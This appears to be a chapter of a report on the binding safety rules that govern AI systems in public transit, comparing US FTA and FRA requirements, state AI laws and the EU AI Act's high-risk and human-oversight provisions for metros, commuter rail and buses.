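Most of the controls described so far come from voluntary guidance or from judgement. Transit agencies also have binding safety duties, which apply to an AI system in much the same way as to a new signal or a new type of bus. What the law demands depends largely on the kind of service. In the United States, metros and buses follow one set of federal safety rules and commuter railways another. In the European Union, the AI Act treats a suburban train differently from a metro train that does the same job. (Cybersecurity duties, such as TSA's directives, come on top of these.)

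### Federal safety plans for metros and buses

The Federal Transit Administration (FTA) requires most transit agencies that receive its money to have a safety plan. The rule is part 673 of Title 49 of the US federal regulations. The July 2026 text, in eCFR's *Public Transportation Agency Safety Plans* (2024), doesn't mention AI, but its section on "management of change" covers any change that could create a hazard. For a dispatch tool that can hold trains, the process would work like this:

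1. The agency decides whether the tool may introduce new hazards or affect safety performance.
2. If so, it identifies the hazards and their possible consequences, such as a train held in a smoky tunnel.
3. It assesses how likely and how severe each consequence is, taking existing safeguards into account.
4. It chooses measures to reduce the risk, such as a timer that releases the train and a button that lets the dispatcher cancel the hold.

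The agency must then monitor its operations for measures that are ineffective or that staff haven't carried out as intended. The rule doesn't require an override, but once an agency names the cancel button as one of these measures, it has to check that the button works and that dispatchers use it.

The first step is the weak point, because the agency itself decides whether a change could affect safety and may never consider this for a model that the supplier replaces overnight. The agency can address this by stating in its safety plan that any new AI command, wider limit or retrained model counts as a change it must assess.

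The duty also varies with the size of the agency and the source of its money:

| Operator | Duty under the FTA rule |
|---|---|
| Metro or light rail | Full safety plan, including management of change |
| Bus operator with more than 100 vehicles in service at peak times | The same |
| Smaller bus operator with federal urban funding | Safety plan and hazard assessment, but no separate process for managing change |
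| Bus operator funded only through the federal programmes for rural areas or for older and disabled people | None |
| Commuter railway under the Federal Railroad Administration | No FTA plan for that service |

A small bus operator with a safety plan must still identify hazards in every part of its system, so the exemption doesn't let it ignore a dangerous dispatch tool. A rural operator may have no such duty, even though its software may be more autonomous than a large agency's.

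In urban areas of 200,000 people or more, if the joint safety committee recommends a safeguard and the accountable executive refuses, the executive must explain the decision in writing and present it to the committee and the board. But the agency must adopt any measure that the committee recommends, on the basis of a risk assessment, under the agency's programme for reducing collisions and assaults on staff. A committee could therefore require a way for bus drivers to turn off an automatic steering aid, if an assessment showed that the aid could contribute to collisions. These powers give front-line staff a stronger position than the AI committees that Echols and CISA propose.

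The accountable executive may delegate tasks but not ultimate accountability for safety performance. The agency must keep its safety plan documents, including the results of its risk assessments, for at least three years. This requirement covers the risk assessment of an AI tool but doesn't clearly cover the tool's decision logs.

### State oversight of metros and light rail

Rail transit has a second layer of supervision that buses lack. Under 49 CFR part 674, every state with a metro, light rail or similar system outside the Federal Railroad Administration's jurisdiction must have a safety oversight agency. The Federal Transit Administration's *49 CFR Part 674 Changes* (2024) describes the revisions to the rule. The state oversight agency must normally be financially and legally independent of the operators it supervises. It approves their safety plans, audits them at least every three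 years, and can order them to correct problems.

WMSC is an oversight agency of this kind. In April 2025 it refused to let Washington Metro extend automatic operation, which shows that a regulator can slow down a technology without any rule written for it.

Under the revised rule, oversight agencies must be able to enter an operator's premises without notice and inspect its equipment, records and data, including the data it uses to assess risks. An inspector could use these powers to check AI systems, for example by asking for the records of a platform camera's false alarms or comparing a dispatch tool's permissions with the safety plan.

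However, the rule requires the state to approve the safety plan and oversee projects in the engineering or construction phase, not to approve each new piece of software before use. A new signalling system is clearly such a project, but a supplier's update to a tool already running in the control centre may not be. The operator should therefore ask its oversight agency in advance which AI changes it wants to see.

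After an accident, the operator must notify both the state agency and the FTA within two hours. This rule covers deaths, two or more injuries, derailments, certain collisions, evacuations for safety reasons and unintended train movements. In the earlier example of failing dispatch advice, the operator would therefore have to report an evacuation from a held train long before the 72-hour cybersecurity deadline.

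The definition of an unintended movement fits automation badly. It covers any moving passenger train that "is not under the control of a driver", whether or not anyone is on board. Read literally, this includes every normal journey on a driverless metro. The FTA presumably means movements that nobody intended, but an AI could also wrongly command a train to start. An operator planning driverless service should agree with the state beforehand on what it must report.

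The rule also allows states and operators to keep an investigation report out of a civil case for damages, so injured passengers may be unable to use the investigators' findings. That makes the AI's own logs more important as evidence.

### Train control software on commuter railways

Commuter railways generally answer to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), whose rules are much more specific about software. Part 236, as published in the eCFR, requires a "product safety plan" for new computer-based signalling and train control. The plan must include a hazard log, a risk assessment, an analysis of how people will use the product, and a description of any backup methods of operation.

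Under the main test, the railway must show "with a high degree of confidence" that the new product won't increase risk compared with what it replaces. A full assessment expresses risk as the cost of preventable accidents, including deaths and injuries, per train mile. Lines that carry passengers also need a figure per passenger mile.

Suppose accidents of the relevant kind cost an average of 20 cents per train mile. A railway expects an AI obstacle detector to prevent 5 cents' worth of them and to cause 2 cents' worth of new ones, for example through sudden braking. The new total is 17 cents, which passes, but the rule also requires a sensitivity analysis to test whether the conclusion holds under different assumptions. If the detector made three times as many dangerous errors as expected, the new accidents would cost 6 cents and the total would reach 21 cents, which fails. Engineers can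 estimate such error rates quite well for relays and circuit boards, but the range of plausible rates for a learned model may be too wide for it to pass.

A new train control system needs the FRA's approval. For other products covered by this part of the rules, the railway sends the FRA a notice at least 180 days before using them in service. The FRA then has 60 days to respond and can demand a full application if the product relies on design or safety concepts outside accepted practice. A learned model that controls braking would probably meet that description.

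The product safety plan must specify how suppliers will immediately notify the railway of any safety-critical software upgrade, patch or revision and the reason for it. Suppliers must also promptly report safety-related failures and newly discovered hazards to every railway that uses the product.

With some exceptions, the law also requires positive train control on lines with regular commuter service. This equipment must prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, unauthorised entry into work zones and movements through wrongly set switches. It works independently of any AI that proposes routes, so it still limits train movements if the AI proposes a bad one. The FTA's safety-plan rule has no similar list of technical functions for metros.

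#### The exemption for dispatching systems

The law regulates dispatching software much more lightly. The product safety rules exempt existing "office systems" (centralised train-dispatching computers and control boards) and future installations of the same technology. The exemption ends if part of an office system performs safety-critical functions within a new train control system or affects that system's safety performance.

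This exemption may help explain the Transportation Trades Department's complaint that no federal rule required testing or certification of BNSF's planning software. How the exemption applies to AI is less clear. A railway could argue that a learned dispatch adviser is simply a better version of its existing computer, and a regulator could reply that a learned model isn't "existing office system technology". The regulator's reading seems more natural for an LLM, but it might not matter if the tool only gives advice and positive train control still checks every movement. A railway should ask the FRA before relying on the exemption.

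#### The closest thing to an override duty

The FRA's rules on human control of automatic trains long predate the current interest in AI. Its design criteria require the operator to be "in-the-loop". Designers must consider systems that require an operator to start the train moving and to stay involved for at least 30 minutes at a time. The system should also give the reasons for its automatic actions and warn the operator before they have to step in.

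The purpose is to keep the operator active enough to notice a problem. The phrase does not mean here that a human approves each command, and the system may control the train between the operator's actions. A railway can use other criteria if it shows the FRA that they are equally suitable.

The training rules are firmer. If a train control system drives the train fully automatically, engineers must start and stop trains by hand on an appropriate number of trips. They must also keep up their skills through four hours of manual driving, four hours in a suitable simulator, or another method that the FRA approves after the railway has consulted the employees' representatives. The safety plan sets how often. Control-centre staff must periodically practise responding to a failure of the train control system. Part of the manual practice recommended earlier is therefore compulsory on commuter lines,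 while metro operators have more freedom to decide.

These FTA and FRA provisions cover AI because it changes a safety risk or forms part of a train control product, but none of them requires an override specifically for AI.

### State laws on AI

State legislatures have written laws and bills that explicitly mention AI. An agency has to check whether each one covers transit and whether it requires human control.

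Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, mainly limits government restrictions on people's use of computers and AI. It also requires organisations whose AI controls critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy. The policy could include an override, but building one that works is much harder than writing the policy. The Act is likely to have little effect on transit because Montana has no metro or light rail.

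California's SB 833, introduced the same year, proposed requiring a person to monitor AI used in critical infrastructure and approve its actions in advance. Advance approval would be too slow for a platform camera that has to stop a train. The bill imposes duties only if it became law, so a Californian agency should check whether it passed and whether its definition of an operator includes local transit districts.

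New York's LOADinG Act, signed in December 2024, concerns automated decision-making by government. Legislators amended it soon afterward, so summaries of the original version can mislead. The law grew out of concern about decisions that affect people's benefits, rights and jobs, and does not fit commands to switches or breakers well. A New York agency should check the amended text mainly if it uses software to help hire or manage staff.

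### Two routes to high-risk status in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that must already meet the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as in employment or critical infrastructure.

For the product route, the AI must be a regulated product itself or a "safety component" of one, and the product must require an independent conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) explain that a component qualifies if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure endangers people or property. An example of the first kind is onboard train AI that monitors speed limits and prevents collisions and derailments.

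AI with very little authority can also qualify as a safety component. The draft's list of safety functions includes detecting worn parts whose failure could hurt someone. A model that warns mechanics about worn train wheels may therefore qualify, even though it only provides information. The four-step rule for authority levels is based on what a command could do, while the AI Act's classification depends on the component's purpose and the consequences of its failure.

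In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component. Under the amendment, AI intended only to improve efficiency, performance or convenience doesn't perform a safety function. The supplier decides the intended purpose, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies under the second test, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. A supplier therefore can't avoid the rules by calling a door-closing system "passenger flow optimisation" if a fault could crush someone's arm.

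The guidelines aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national regulators to follow the Commission's approach. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy (2026). The draft predates the July amendment, so the final text should differ at least on safety components.

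### The infrastructure route leaves out rail

Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It doesn't name railways. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), AI falls in this category under the draft guidelines only if it directly protects the physical infrastructure from harm and its user is a "critical entity", an organisation that a government has designated under a separate EU directive on resilience. Whether a transit operator's software is high-risk under this category therefore depends partly on whether the operator has been designated.

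The draft's most relevant examples for transit are about roads. AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, while AI that only provides information about traffic flow isn't. A system that changes traffic lights for approaching trams could be classified either way. If it protects people from collisions at a junction, it resembles the first example. If it only requests a longer green light and a conventional controller prevents conflicting signals, the case for calling it a safety component is much weaker.

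It is similarly unclear whether providing traction power to an agency's own trains counts as "the supply of electricity". Even if it does, the draft excludes software that optimises a grid by forecasting demand if separate systems handle the core safety functions. An agency that keeps its minimum-voltage limit in a conventional controller would therefore have a good argument that its power-trimming AI isn't high-risk.

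McCann FitzGerald notes that designated operators don't have to tell suppliers that they are designated. They can instead use their purchasing documents to require compliance with the high-risk rules. An operator that isn't designated could use the same contract term.

Annex III can also apply to AI that a transit agency uses to manage its staff. It covers employment (Lewis Silkin, 2026), including AI that allocates tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits. Software that assigns the hardest routes based on drivers' past performance may therefore be high-risk, even though it does not interact with a control system, while software that assigns a late trip to the nearest available bus probably falls outside this category.

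### Commuter rail, metros and trams

The Act covers main-line railways through the product route, because Annex I includes the EU directive on rail interoperability. Products in Section A of the annex, such as lifts, have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Railways and motor vehicles are in Section B, where most requirements come from sector laws, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains. According to the European Commission's draft, only the classification rule and a few other articles apply directly to high-risk AI in Section B.

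Article 106 of the AI Act is meant to connect the two by adding a paragraph to the interoperability directive, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 106*. Under that paragraph, when the Commission adopts later rail acts that concern AI safety components, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account". The article sets no deadline for adopting such acts, and taking a requirement into account may mean less than copying it. The introduction to the July amendment goes further, stating that the sector laws will "in due course" incorporate corresponding requirements.

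The cross-reference covers Articles 8 to 15, which govern the design of the AI and include human oversight, but omits Article 26, which sets the duties of the organisation that uses the AI. A future rail act could therefore require suppliers to build in an override without adopting the AI Act's rules on who operates it.

Article 1 of the rail interoperability directive excludes metros, trams, light rail vehicles and local networks that are separate from the main railway. Under the European Commission's draft, the AI Act doesn't extend product laws to products they don't already cover. AI that brakes metro trains or keeps them apart therefore isn't high-risk through that directive. Annex III doesn't name rail either, so this AI can fall outside the high-risk class if no other listed product law or use applies.

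National law still applies. In Germany, for example, trams and most metros come under a national regulation on their construction and operation, and a technical supervisory authority checks new systems. A metro operator therefore can't install an untested AI driver, even though the AI Act doesn't cover it. But the protection depends on what each country's regulator asks for, so a supplier may face different requirements in Berlin and Paris.

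The division creates odd differences within a single station. A lift is a Section A product, and the Commission's draft gives AI that controls lift doors as an example of a safety component. That AI could have to meet the Act's full human-oversight requirements, while the AI on a metro train does not. An escalator is machinery, which the July amendment moved from Section A to Section B, so the high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to it either.

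### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Where the high-risk rules apply in full, Article 14 requires suppliers to design the AI so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. The design must help them stay aware that people tend to trust automation too much.

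Article 14 requires human oversight to match the risk, the AI's autonomy and the context. It doesn't require a person to approve every decision, so a system that acts alone within limits can comply. However, it sets no response times, so an override can satisfy the wording and still come too late.

Article 26 covers the "deployer", which for these purposes is the transit agency. Its main duties are to:

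- follow the supplier's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that input data under the agency's control is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities if it presents a serious risk
- keep the automatic logs under the agency's control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise
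- tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace.

The duty to give overseers authority supports the rule that a controller may suspend the AI without asking a manager. The duty to inform workers gives European unions part of what American rail unions are asking for, but it does not include a right to bargain. Six months of logs is short for an accident investigation, so keeping logs for the three years suggested earlier would still be sensible.

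Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use AI to take steps to help their staff understand it, whether or not the system is high-risk. The July amendment softened this duty, which previously required a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. The law firm Lewis Silkin advises documenting training and says the stricter training duty for high-risk systems remains. A metro operator outside the high-risk rules should therefore train the dispatchers who use its AI.

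### When the European rules apply

The amendment to the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed most of the rules for high-risk AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as road traffic and employment |
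| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for the products in Annex I, such as lifts; for rail, the main requirements depend on later rail acts |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant start date are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design. For public authorities, this exemption isn't open-ended. Mondaq's July update found their position unclear, but Orrick and McCann FitzGerald give 2030 as the deadline for compliance. Many European cities hire private companies to run their buses and trains, so an agency should establish whether its AI counts as intended for a public authority. It should also ask the supplier whether planned retraining could count as a significant design change and end the exemption early.

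Delays in technical standards were one reason for the postponement. A supplier that follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of these standards, on quality management. An agency writing a contract now therefore has no finished EU standard for human oversight to cite.

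The wait can be used for trials. The amendment lets EU countries permit real-world testing of high-risk AI in Section B products, including main-line trains, under a national framework that they notify to the Commission. The tests must still follow rail law.

### Four systems under both regimes

The table applies these rules to four systems. The European classifications are provisional because they rely partly on draft guidelines.

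| System | United States | European Union | Human control required by these rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras that stop metro trains | FTA safety plan, including management of change; state oversight | Probably not high-risk through the rail or infrastructure provisions; national metro law applies | US: whatever the agency's own safety plan sets. EU: depends on national law |
| Obstacle detection that brakes commuter trains | FRA product safety plan, if it is part of train control | Probably high-risk, in Section B | US: operator "in-the-loop", or an equally suitable design. EU: depends on later rail acts |
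| AI that trims a metro's traction power | FTA safety plan, including management of change; state oversight | Probably not high-risk if a separate controller handles safety | US: whatever the agency's own safety plan sets. EU: none specific to AI |
| AI that assigns bus trips | Depends on the operator's size and funding | Not high-risk as a safety component; may be high-risk if it judges individual drivers | US: none specific to AI. EU: Articles 14 and 26, if it falls under employment |

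The legal requirements don't closely match the danger a system poses. Bus assignment could face more detailed European oversight rules than a camera used to decide whether to stop a metro train. An agency that based its safeguards on legal category alone would misdirect much of its effort.

### Whether to add another layer

Railway companies have a reasonable case against applying the AI Act to trains directly. A new train or signalling system already needs a safety case, independent assessment and official authorisation. A second approval for the AI inside it could mean that two assessors examine the same braking function under different rules. Both might have to review each retraining, which would discourage suppliers from fixing known faults. The delay can also reduce safety if it keeps a useful obstacle detector out of service.

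EU legislators accepted part of this argument for other industries. They acknowledge in the amendment that missing standards and late national arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendment also lets the Commission limit AI Act duties where a Section A product law already gives equivalent protection.

That condition is hard for rail to meet, because the existing safety standards cover so little about learned models. A railway can't claim that its current approval process duplicates the AI Act's requirements on training data or human oversight if the process never examines them. The gap is wider for metros, which don't have Article 106 to prompt new rules, though passengers have no reason to expect less protection from an AI driver on a metro than on a suburban train.

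The better solution is to add the missing questions to the approvals that railways already need. The Commission could write the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 into its rail acts, along with the user's duties that Article 106 leaves out. National metro authorities could ask for the same evidence without waiting for EU legislation. In the United States, the FTA could state in guidance that any AI able to send commands to operating equipment counts as a change under the safety-plan rule. The guidance would need to cover small and rural bus operators separately, since that part of the rule doesn't bind them.

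This would still require work from suppliers, and regulators would need staff who can evaluate a machine-learning model. But one assessor would assess the whole train, including what happens when the driver or controller overrides the AI.
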